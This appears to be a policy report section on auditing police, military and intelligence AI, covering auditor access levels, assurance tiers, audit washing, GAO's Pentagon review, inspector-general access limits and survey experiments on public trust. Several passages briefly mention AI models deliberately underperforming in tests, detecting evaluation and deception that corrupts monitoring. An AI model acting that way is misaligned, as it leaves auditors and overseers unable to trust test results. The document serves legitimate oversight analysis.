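An auditor who can only feed a system inputs and look at the outputs can measure its errors, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers. But such a test doesn't show whether the police use the same software version and threshold on the street.

Using interviews and documents, an auditor can ask officers which threshold they use, find out whether they know that a match is only a lead, and compare their answers with the force's written policy. But these methods can't reveal an error that nobody in the force has noticed, and officers may describe the policy rather than what they do.

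Data and logs show what happened to real people. If the force keeps them, an auditor can count how many alerts led to a stop, see who added each photograph to the watchlist, and check whether officers ever reject a match. Logs are also the best way to catch deliberate misuse, provided that officers can't edit them. But they can't show which wanted people the cameras missed.

The deepest access is to the model itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI to be able to examine a model's internal workings and test it with its safeguards removed. This access shows what the model might do if its safeguards failed, and can help reveal whether the model deliberately performs worse in tests. An auditor may also need technical access to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the test.

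Deeper access isn't always more useful, though. Auditors could have found from the logs that Essex Police had loaded a thumbnail onto a watchlist, but not by studying the inside of the face-matching model. Access to the model matters more for a general-purpose system that summarises intelligence, because it may be able to detect that it is being tested.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access in the four levels of assurance they propose for companies building the most advanced models. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

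| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could find | What could escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; mainly outputs, with some documents and interviews | Faults that standard tests reveal | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; internal records, samples of logs and wider interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
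| 3. High | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

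The scale would be useful to governments mainly because auditors who use it have to state what their audit could not have found. When a police force says an independent expert has "audited" its cameras, it could mean a three-week test or a two-year investigation. If the force had to state the audit's level, the public would know how much the auditor had taken on trust.

Auditing all 445 high-impact US federal uses would cost an estimated $134 million to $267 million even at level 1, the lowest level, which looks too high for routine use. The real cost would probably be much lower, because auditing a camera system is simpler than auditing a leading AI company and several agencies may use the same product. Agencies could also reserve the higher levels for systems that can do the most harm. A level 1 audit is close to useless for checking whether officials are secretly using a watchlist against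 protesters, because auditors at that level assume that nobody is hiding anything.

To work for government, the levels would need separate grades for an agency and its supplier, because an auditor usually has to examine both. An audit office may have a legal right to all of a police force's records but no right to see the supplier's software, and a single grade would hide this difference. Agencies could give auditors more access to suppliers by writing it into the contract when they buy a system. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audits in public purchasing, with especially strict requirements for health and defence. They add that the highest level might require auditors with security clearances.

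They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. A Dutch court took a similar approach when it stopped the SyRI welfare-fraud system. If auditors of police software did the same, a supplier could no longer protect a weak product just by calling it a trade secret.

### Audit washing and the case for weak audits

Audit washing is the use of a weak audit to make a poor or untested system look sound. It can happen even when the auditor is honest, because a supplier or official may describe accurate results from a narrow test as proof that the whole system works. Gerchick and colleagues found that one supplier of hiring software said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit didn't appear to include how many people from each group the software had assessed, or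 whether any data were missing.

Courts can make the same mistake even when no one means to mislead them. None of the five audits established that a laboratory knows when its software fails, but a judge who hears that a laboratory complied with ASB 018 may reasonably assume that it does.

The best argument for weak audits is that they leave records others can use later. New York's comptroller could find 17 possible violations only because companies had published their audits. In two federal criminal cases that Jin and colleagues cite, the courts excluded DNA results because the samples were outside the range that the laboratory had tested. Without the laboratories' audits, the defence would have had much less to argue with. A law requiring audits may also change behaviour even if the audits are poor. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using screening software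 for jobs in New York City to comply.

But this defence depends on specific records and on someone keeping them. A court can't hold a laboratory to a limit that its audit never set. In New York, some employers and auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they saved a proper copy. Someone also has to act on the records, and the city refused to fully investigate the violations the comptroller found.

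These studies support the claim that a compulsory audit can reveal very little about a system. They don't show that compulsory audits are useless, because none of them measured whether audited software makes fewer mistakes or discriminates less than unaudited software. *Null Compliance* argues that researchers can't tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because they don't know which employers use the software.

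Several of these faults would be easy to fix. A standard for police software could require testers to state the highest acceptable error rate before starting, include the officers who will use the system in the test, and list the conditions in which officers must not use it. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of every audit, including old ones, which would stop reports from disappearing. If agencies also had to register each system before using it, outsiders could see which systems had not been audited.

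A fixed pass mark would be harder to get right. It would give auditors a clear way to fail a system but also give suppliers a stronger reason to choose easy test data or a friendly auditor. Someone would therefore need to repeat a random sample of the audits, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

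## Scrutiny of military and intelligence AI

A public register of audits is of little use for a system whose existence is secret. Armed forces use AI to find targets in drone footage, intelligence agencies use it to sort the information they collect, and neither wants an enemy to know how well it works. Outsiders examine these systems, but mostly out of public view. They publish more about their own access and staffing than about how often the systems are wrong.

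Many of the rules for police AI don't apply to military and intelligence AI. The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it, so a company that analyses satellite pictures for an army is exempt too. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act does cover the police's use of face-matching software that the army lends them for a burglary investigation. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so outside review of a French intelligence system depends on French law. In the United States, the federal rules on high-impact AI exempt national security systems, and GAO notes that the Defense Department doesn't have to submit the list of AI uses that other agencies must.

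### How reviewers examine secret systems

Inspectors with security clearances carry out much of the scrutiny of military and intelligence AI by reading classified records and questioning staff. Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 agencies and offices that make up the US intelligence community. One of them, the Intelligence Community Inspector General, can examine programmes across all 18.

Legislators question officials in closed hearings and can put secret spending limits into law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a classified annex that details the intelligence budget. Any senator may read the annex under the committee's rules, but the public can't.

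Weapons also go through operational testing. Before the Pentagon buys a major weapon in quantity, ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat, and an office independent of the programme's managers judges whether it works. This is the closest military equivalent to testing a police camera by having volunteers walk past it.

The public sometimes gets a summary. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) has two complete versions, one classified and one public. The public version can contain very little detail. In one entry, the office says only that it will inspect "a sensitive IC program" and refers readers to the classified version. From a summary like this, the public can learn that someone is looking, but not what they found.

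### The Pentagon's 378 uses

GAO's review of the Defense Department, published on 14 October 2026, is the fullest recent public account of American military AI. Department officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February, and according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), they thought the real total was probably higher. The best known use is Maven, which GAO says automatically detects and identifies objects in images and video so that commanders can locate them and analysts know where to look.

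The department calls its approach to safety "Responsible AI". It adopted a set of ethical principles in 2020, added six broad tenets in 2021, and in 2022 published a plan with 64 lines of work. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the army, navy and other parts of the department are supposed to carry it out.

GAO surveyed ten of those parts in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the department's five armed services, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and two intelligence agencies, one of which specialises in maps and satellite images. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

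| Safeguard | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Guidance sets up an oversight body | 9 had done this or started to |
| Guidance sets up oversight activities | 7 had taken steps |
| Someone will continuously monitor the outputs after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| The office has identified operational risks | 6 said yes, 4 said no |
| The system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said none did |

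Almost every part of the department had created a committee or was creating one, but safeguards closer to the system were less common. The four answers about requirements matter because a tester can hold a supplier to a requirement. A system with no requirements that match the tenets may still be safe, since ordinary engineering requirements also cover reliability. It is more worrying that three respondents didn't know whether anyone would watch the outputs of a system their own organisation had selected or was using.

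Two respondents described practical obstacles. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the riskiest systems presumably run. The Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

In 2023 the department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI division, including an ethicist, but by February 2026 it had filled only three. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where parts of the department share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department said that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were still unfinished.

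GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter setting out members' responsibilities and how often they should meet. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar subjects. One of those was to set a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce, and GAO had received no new information about it by September 2025. According to GAO, the department has followed some of its advice, such as setting up an annual review of the department's AI strategy.

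The review has the same weakness as most of the civilian audits. GAO asked officials about their safeguards but didn't report how often the target recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank. GAO also acknowledges that ten uses are too few to represent all 378. If the department carried out both recommendations, it would have a better-run council and more staff, but Congress still wouldn't know whether the systems worked.

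The central office has since become harder to follow from outside. In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered agencies to use that term for AI. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now names only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. The Pentagon has good reason to keep secret how Maven finds targets, but an enemy would probably gain little from knowing who is accountable for the system.

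### A strategy that puts speed first

The department changed its priorities after GAO's survey. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI does not do quite what its users intend.

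Several of his orders affect scrutiny directly:

- The department should be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", a list that includes testing and certification.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not set by statute.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and the department must use models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications.

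The strategy also calls for measurement, but mainly of how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on use and mission impact. A manager whose budget grows with the number of users has little reason to look for errors. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators within days, which could catch obvious faults much sooner than an annual audit would. But operators can't report mistakes they don't notice, such as a vehicle that the software failed to flag.

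The 30-day target would also make slow audits outdated. GAO's review took about two years, long enough in principle for the department to replace a model more than 20 times. Reviewers could keep up only by maintaining a set of tests to run on every new version. They would have to keep changing those tests, because suppliers could tune their products to familiar ones and some models can detect that they are being tested.

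The Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own policies, which probably include much of the Responsible AI guidance that GAO examined, but it can't waive an act of Congress. Safeguards written into law are therefore much more secure than those the department has imposed on itself.

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created one such safeguard, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983. According to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, Congress acted after failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and deadly malfunctions of the M16 rifle. Two years later the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York after operational tests showed it performed badly.

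In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by more than half. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cites unnamed sources who said he ordered the cut at least partly because the office, whose job is to oversee weapons testing, planned to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield.

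Congress told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to rely on GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), which found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some were overseeing programmes they lacked the expertise to judge. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that nearly 100 civilian posts were lost.

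The office also oversees few of the programmes on a fast-track route for buying new weapons. In February 2026 its oversight list included just 15 of about 110, Military Times reports, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to examine more of them. The law doesn't explicitly require it to oversee fast-track or classified programmes. GAO asked Congress to consider whether to require this, and whether the office needs more secure workspace to review classified programmes. These figures cover weapons of every kind, but the gaps are likely to affect AI more than most, because it changes quickly, which suits fast-track buying, and few testers know how to evaluate it.

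The public has also lost access to the office's reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on the armed services committees, objected in a letter to Hegseth. Testers can do excellent work in secret, but people outside the government then can't check whether the Pentagon fixed the faults.

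### Auditing AI at the FBI and the drug agency

In 2022 Congress told every inspector general in the intelligence community to audit AI by December 2024. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered the FBI and the small intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The auditors interviewed officials and read their policies.

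Both agencies were at an early stage with AI. The FBI had written an AI policy, set up an ethics council and begun a list of its AI uses. The DEA office had one AI tool, which another intelligence agency had provided, and the auditors thought it should explore more. About 18 months after the June 2023 deadline, neither had completed a required report to Congress on its AI work.

The auditors checked 15 legal requirements. The DEA office and the FBI could not meet ten of them until the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, acted. Of the other five, the DEA office had met four and the FBI three. The auditors made five recommendations.

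These auditors were independent and could examine national security work, but Congress had mainly asked them whether the agencies were adopting AI quickly enough. The law also required them to check whether the agencies followed official guidance on accuracy and ethics, but they still listed a possible backlog of cases at the FBI's ethics council as a barrier to adoption. An auditor with different instructions might have asked whether the council had enough staff to examine each case properly.

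The finding most relevant to malfunctions is that the FBI may not know when it is using AI. Commercial products can contain AI features that the bureau can't verify without technical details, which suppliers don't usually provide. A list of AI uses would miss these features, and so would any auditor who started from the list.

### A legal right without a login

The Intelligence Community Inspector General, Christopher Fox, has a broad legal right of access to information, and secrecy alone is not a valid reason to refuse him. But in *Statement for the Record*, submitted for a closed House intelligence committee hearing in June, Fox (2026) said his office can't look "directly under the hood" because the agencies control their own systems and records. He accused them of "delay, deter, deny" tactics that could stretch an investigation of a few weeks into months or years.

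According to his six-monthly report, the office lacks the technical means to retrieve most records held outside the headquarters of the Director of National Intelligence. It often has to ask the agency's staff to retrieve them, and those staff may work closely with the people under investigation, or even for them. In an AI audit, the team that runs a targeting system could end up choosing which of its logs the inspector sees.

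One of Fox's cases closely resembles misuse of a watchlist. In June 2021 a contractor searched the security files of 159 people without authorisation. Someone detected the searches, presumably because the system recorded them, but the response took more than two and a half years. The inspector general's office had to wait 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, and removing the contractor from intelligence work took another 15 months.

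Fox wants Congress to give his office criminal investigators and explicit power to inspect every system, with no exception for "novel technologies". He has an interest in gaining more power, and none of his examples concerns AI. His complaint about access is still credible, because he was criticising the government that appointed him. His office's public list of five completed and 12 current projects doesn't name an audit of AI, although the office's earlier work on AI led to several provisions in the 2026 intelligence law. The sensitive programme it plans to inspect might use AI, but the public can't tell.

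Congress may not know much more. The Senate committee's bill for 2027 would require the Director of National Intelligence to identify how intelligence agencies use AI in choosing lethal targets, and to tell the committees about any novel use of AI before it begins. It would also require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting. This seems like basic information for an overseer, and the committee would be unlikely to ask for it if it already received all of it. The bill was not yet law when the committee reported it in August 2026, and it would have the Director, who leads the agencies, review their targeting.

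The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is even weaker. This five-member bipartisan body reviews surveillance and counter-terrorism programmes for their effect on Americans' rights. President Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican. According to The Record, the board can't open or close projects with only one member, though its staff can continue work it has already approved.

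Two of the removed members sued. A judge ruled in May 2025 that firing them was illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling. It then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire the heads of independent agencies (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Supreme Court sided with the president in June 2026, so the two are unlikely to return. Even with new members, the board would find it harder to criticise a programme the president cared about.

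### Britain and the Netherlands

Some European overseers have better access. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, can demand any document from the intelligence agencies and require their help in using their computer systems. Judges in the commissioner's office must also approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants, which gives the agencies a strong reason to cooperate. The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has roughly the access Fox wants. It can search the systems of both Dutch intelligence services directly, without asking their staff to find each record.

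Inspectors with full legal access can still miss faults, though. In February 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, told the commissioner that it might be breaking the rules on how it stored people's data and for how long. A tribunal later ruled that serious failings went back to late 2014. Inspectors had visited MI5 throughout that period with the legal right to see everything, but they had not found the problem because they depended on MI5 to tell them where to look. An inspector could just as easily overlook a badly designed AI model among an agency's thousands of systems.

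The two countries also differ in what they publish. The British commissioner reports mainly once a year, to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publication. The Dutch committee publishes separate reports on particular subjects and puts secret material in a classified annex. In 2022 it reported on software that automatically searches and combines information from open sources, including leaked personal data, and concluded that the law did not protect people well enough against such tools. The report gave the Dutch parliament something specific to debate, but it covered legality and safeguards, not how often the software linked the wrong people.

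### Leaks, delay and lost advantage

Every reviewer is one more person who could leak a secret. The risk grows when a reviewer keeps a single file on the weaknesses of many systems, because a spy who stole it would learn more than from any single agency. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading logs on the agency's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

Outside review can also prevent leaks. Fox points out that people with security clearances need a lawful way to report serious problems, and an analyst who doesn't trust the inspector general may go to a newspaper instead. Over five years, his office received 52 complaints through the main legal channel for urgent concerns. Agencies leak as well. In another of Fox's cases, a draft memo that one agency shared with another reached at least three other government bodies and then the press. Nobody has published a count showing whether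 reviewers leak more or less often than the people they review.

Delay is a stronger objection to testing in war than in peacetime. Hegseth says that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He has a point, since soldiers may die if testers hold back finished drone-detection software for six months. But they may also die if the software fails in rain after they have stopped watching the sky. Commanders can often avoid the choice by giving new software to a few units that keep their old equipment, while testers record what the software misses. This works well for detecting drones but much less well for a system that chooses what to bomb, because nobody can reverse a wrong strike.

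Hegseth and his critics also disagree about whether testing makes the military lose its advantage over rivals. The department argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI would speed up adoption because troops use a tool sooner when they trust it, and GAO repeats the argument. It is plausible, but neither the department nor GAO has measured the effect, and troops might adopt an untested tool just as quickly if their commanders told them to.

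The best argument for secrecy is that publishing a fault helps an enemy. If an enemy read that target recognition fails in fog, it would move its forces in fog. This justifies keeping the details of faults secret, but the Pentagon could still safely publish how many AI systems it has tested independently, how many failed, and how many known faults remain open after a year. Voters could tell from these totals whether anyone was checking the systems, and an enemy would learn little.

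### Help from an AI supplier

Reviewers with too few staff could use AI to read more records. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026), OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and product credits to the public bodies that oversee democratic governments. Over the following year, it also plans to test tools that help reviewers trace how AI contributed to a government decision by examining what officials entered, what the system produced and which other software the system used.

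The offer addresses a real problem, because an AI agent can take thousands of steps in an afternoon, too many for an inspector reading printed logs to keep up with. OpenAI says the overseers, not the company, will control the evidence and findings, and will still judge whether the government acted lawfully. The tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible".

But OpenAI also supplies AI for national security work, so it would be equipping the people who review its customers. A reviewer who depends on the company's free credits may hesitate to report that its model misled an analyst. Free credits can also lead to a paid contract once staff have learned to use the product. The announcement doesn't discuss either problem.

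An overseer may also miss an agency's AI errors if both use models from the same family. If the agency's model misinterprets a dialect when translating an intercepted call, the overseer's model could make the same mistake when checking the translation.

The sum is also small. It is less than half of what the Pentagon's test office received in 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes, and it would pay for eight to 16 of the least thorough audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate for leading AI companies. Overseers could reasonably accept the training and use the tools to sort records if they checked OpenAI's own systems with another supplier's model. Better still, legislatures could pay for the tools, or several suppliers could contribute to a fund that none of them controlled, much like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors.

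The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not fill the gap either. AI companies signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. Nothing in the reported terms would let the auditors examine how a government agency uses AI, so an auditor checking OpenAI's internal controls would not find out whether a military analyst had looked at the picture before approving the target. The auditors could still help indirectly if they found a flaw in a model that the Pentagon also uses and the company passed on the warning.

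## Whether scrutiny raises public trust

Few people will read an audit of a police camera, and almost nobody outside government will read one of a military targeting system. Most people will hear, at most, that a review took place and whether the findings were good. Surveys measure how much oversight people say they want, and a few experiments test whether hearing about oversight changes their trust in the police or the government. Much less evidence exists on how trust changes after a reviewer publishes a fault.

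Researchers have mostly asked people for their opinions of AI rather than tested what changes those opinions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and only 12.4% (about 31 studies) used survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers.

### What people say they want

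Schiff and colleagues cite research in which 68% of Americans favoured civilian police review boards with moderate powers and 60% favoured boards with strong ones. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, consulted the public for three years about facial recognition and similar technologies, and found that people wanted stronger laws, minimum standards and independent oversight.

The largest recent survey on police facial recognition, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), covered 3,920 adults in England and Wales in January 2025. None of the questions that the Home Office has published is about whether anyone outside the police should check the technology. Overall, 64% supported police use and 11% opposed it. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all.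 The most common worry was misuse or hacking, which 68% chose from a list, while 49% chose false identification and 20% chose bias.

In February 2025 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, surveyed 3,216 people across the UK about what regulation of police facial recognition should achieve. Each person chose three priorities, and 53% included accuracy, 35% police training and 33% a lack of bias. About 80% wanted an officer to review each match, and as many wanted more than one officer to do so. A careful police force could provide all of this without an outside reviewer. Respondents may not mind who does the checking, or they may never have thought about it.

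Many respondents also seemed unsure what the current rules were. Nearly half (48%) agreed that the level of regulation was appropriate, and 38% were neutral. While 91% thought all UK forces should follow the same rules, only 42% thought they already did. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of over 2,000 adults conducted with the civil liberties group Liberty, asked about safeguards and oversight, including how police should report errors, and found large gaps in people's knowledge of how little regulation exists. Some people who are satisfied with the current rules may therefore think police face more regulation than they do. One member of an ICO focus group in London assumed that there must be some rules but wondered whether the police would follow them.

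Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the ICO survey, 49% believed that facial recognition might work less well for some groups, yet only 20% had chosen bias as a concern in the Home Office survey a month earlier. In the ICO survey, 70% said that police should announce when and where they use live facial recognition. But when respondents were told that wanted people could then avoid the cameras, 61% preferred effectiveness to transparency. Support for independent audits might similarly fall if respondents were told about their cost or the delays they cause.

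Polls paid for by opposing sides both found that many people want conditions on police use of facial recognition. In Liberty's *Britons say Government getting it wrong on privacy* (2026), more than four in ten said police should use it only once laws are in place to regulate it. Enfield Dispatch's *Proper oversight needed for police using facial recognition technology* reports a poll commissioned by a facial recognition supplier, in which 70% of Londoners supported police use, but more than half wanted it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards.

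The Police Foundation's *A safer city through technology?* (2026) reports that 40% of Londoners opposed the police using AI "generally" and 33% supported it. Support was usually 60% or more when the survey described a specific use, such as linking crimes. People in the focus groups wanted the police to explain their technology and safeguards, show that the technology was useful and keep a human accountable. The police could do all of this themselves, but their assurances would reassure only people who believe them. Among Londoners planning to vote Labour, 62% trusted the Metropolitan Police, compared with 31% of those planning to vote Green.

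Outside scrutiny could probably do most to reassure people who accept facial recognition but doubt the police. Ritchie and Gray, in *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*, describe a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales. Almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to search for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. So at least about a quarter of respondents were comfortable with the searches but did not trust the police to use the technology responsibly.

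People often predict that safeguards would make them more supportive. Police1's *6 in 10 favor keeping existing police ALPR programs despite broader opposition* (2026) describes a survey in which 54% opposed police cameras that read licence plates, but many said that additional safeguards would increase their support. The ICO went a little further by telling people about the legal limits on officers photographing someone in the street to identify them, then asking whether this had changed how they felt. Just over half (52%) said they were more comfortable, 7% said less, and 36% said it made no difference. But there was no comparison group, and asking people whether information has reassured them encourages them to say yes. The information also didn't mention anyone who would enforce the rules it described.

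### When a review board and a police chief disagree

Schiff and colleagues tested whether outside oversight makes people trust a police investigation more. In August 2024 they gave 2,503 American adults a short story about a police officer who swore at someone, used a taser or fired a gun while serving an arrest warrant. Each person read one of six versions, chosen at random. In two versions, only the police department investigated, and the chief announced that the officer had acted either appropriately or inappropriately. In the other four, a civilian review board also investigated and either agreed or disagreed with the chief.

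On average, adding a board did not make the investigation seem fairer. Ratings rose by 0.03 on a five-point scale, and the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.12. The board supported the chief in half the stories where it appeared and contradicted the chief in the other half, so the average could hide a small benefit from agreement.

The researchers also asked whether people trusted the chief to make fair decisions in future. The table compares each result with the result from the version in which the chief made the same finding alone.

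| Chief's finding | Board's finding | Change in trust in the chief |
|---|---|---|
| Officer acted appropriately | Agreed | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Officer acted appropriately | Disagreed | −0.35 |
| Officer acted inappropriately | Agreed | No detectable change |
| Officer acted inappropriately | Disagreed | −0.41 |

Disagreement therefore reduced trust much more than agreement increased it. If the gain of 0.12 is real, a board that reviews cases in which the chief cleared the officer would reduce trust in the chief if it disagreed in more than about a quarter of them. A board that disagreed in one case in ten would slightly increase trust, though one that never disagreed would be no use as a check. Newspapers are also more likely to report a disagreement than an agreement, so the public may overestimate how often the board disagrees.

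People seemed to side with whoever reached the conclusion they preferred. When the board found misconduct and the chief did not, 69% of Democrats agreed with the board and 61% of Republicans agreed with the chief. When the two swapped positions, 70% of Democrats agreed with the chief and 66% of Republicans with the board.

People who strongly disliked the police did find the investigation fairer when a board took part. For people who liked the police, the board made no difference or slightly lowered their rating. Reformers often create boards to reassure people who distrust the police, so this result is better for oversight than the average suggests, and a government that measures only average trust would miss it.

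The experiment bears on AI audits only indirectly. The board judged whether one officer had behaved properly, a subject on which Americans already divide along party lines, whereas few people have partisan views about a match threshold. An auditor can also count errors, which leaves less room for taking sides, although the dispute over ShotSpotter shows that two sides can still publish very different figures for the same system. The story in the experiment also ended with the board's findings. A police force can respond to a bad audit by accepting it and fixing the software, and readers might react quite differently to a story that included this response.

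An agency that publicly disputes an audit may lose more trust than one that accepts it, and this is probably the result most likely to apply to AI. The risk of losing trust may be one reason agencies accept nearly every recommendation, even when they then do little about it.

### Experiments on government AI

*Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment by much of the same team. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read about a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The researchers randomly varied whether the agency was the local sheriff's office or the FBI, whether the tool predicted crime or looked for officer misconduct, and whether the agency admitted that it lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version warned that such tools might make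 errors and violate privacy.

People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. The purpose of the tool made little difference on average. The admission about resources and expertise had almost no effect on trust, support for the tool or willingness to pay for it.

This suggests that the public may not reward agencies for being competent. If people don't react when an agency says it isn't ready, they may not react when an auditor says so either. But the agency's statement in the experiment was mild, since it also said it hoped to have the resources in future. Some people may have given the agency credit for honesty, which would have offset their doubts about its competence. An auditor's finding would be blunter and would come from outside the agency. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public, and the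 researchers leave oversight and accountability for later work.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested what happens when people learn about the problems with AI. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK, and each read three descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and decisions about bail. Some descriptions had officials doing the work. Others had AI doing it, with benefits such as greater efficiency. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three problems:

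- officials could come to depend on the AI and lose the ability to do the work themselves;
- people might be unable to challenge its decisions effectively;
- nobody could easily see how it reached them.

When people read only about the benefits, their trust in government was about a third of a standard deviation higher than in the version where officials did the work. But their feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Reading about any of the three problems raised that feeling to about 5.4 and pushed trust below the level for human officials. About two-thirds of the people who read about a problem wanted the government to use less AI.

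An audit report often gives people this kind of bad news, so the experiment suggests that publishing one could reduce trust in the short term. The experiment doesn't show whether oversight would limit the damage, because none of the descriptions said that an outsider had examined the system or that anyone had fixed the problem. Auditors and courts exist to reduce two of the problems, secrecy and the difficulty of challenging a decision. A useful follow-up would state in some descriptions that an independent auditor checks the system every year, and measure how much trust returns.

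Certification is closer to an AI audit than a police review board is. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues studied labels certifying that an AI system had met an auditor's standards. In their survey of 302 people, the labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, the labels eased worries about privacy more than worries about the AI's performance.

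This is the most encouraging result for auditors, but a weak audit could raise trust as much as a thorough one, because a label looks the same whether the auditor was strict or lax. To find out whether people can tell the difference, an experiment would have to vary the quality of the audit as well as whether there was one. For example, researchers could tell some people that the auditor tested the cameras in the street with hundreds of volunteers, and others that the auditor only read the supplier's documents. If both groups then trusted the cameras equally, the label would be helping audit washing.

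### After a fault becomes public

On 4 December 2025, Britain's Home Office published the finding that its software for searching custody photographs was biased. On the same day it published a survey of 3,920 adults, which found 64% support. The respondents had answered in January, when the department knew about the bias but they did not, so the survey does not show how the finding affected public trust.

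Ritchie and Gray surveyed people the month after the disclosure, repeating questions they had asked in 2020. Comfort with watchlist searches had barely changed, but trust in the police to use the technology responsibly had fallen from 63% to about 55%. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall that large, although the 2020 survey covered the whole UK and the later one only England and Wales.

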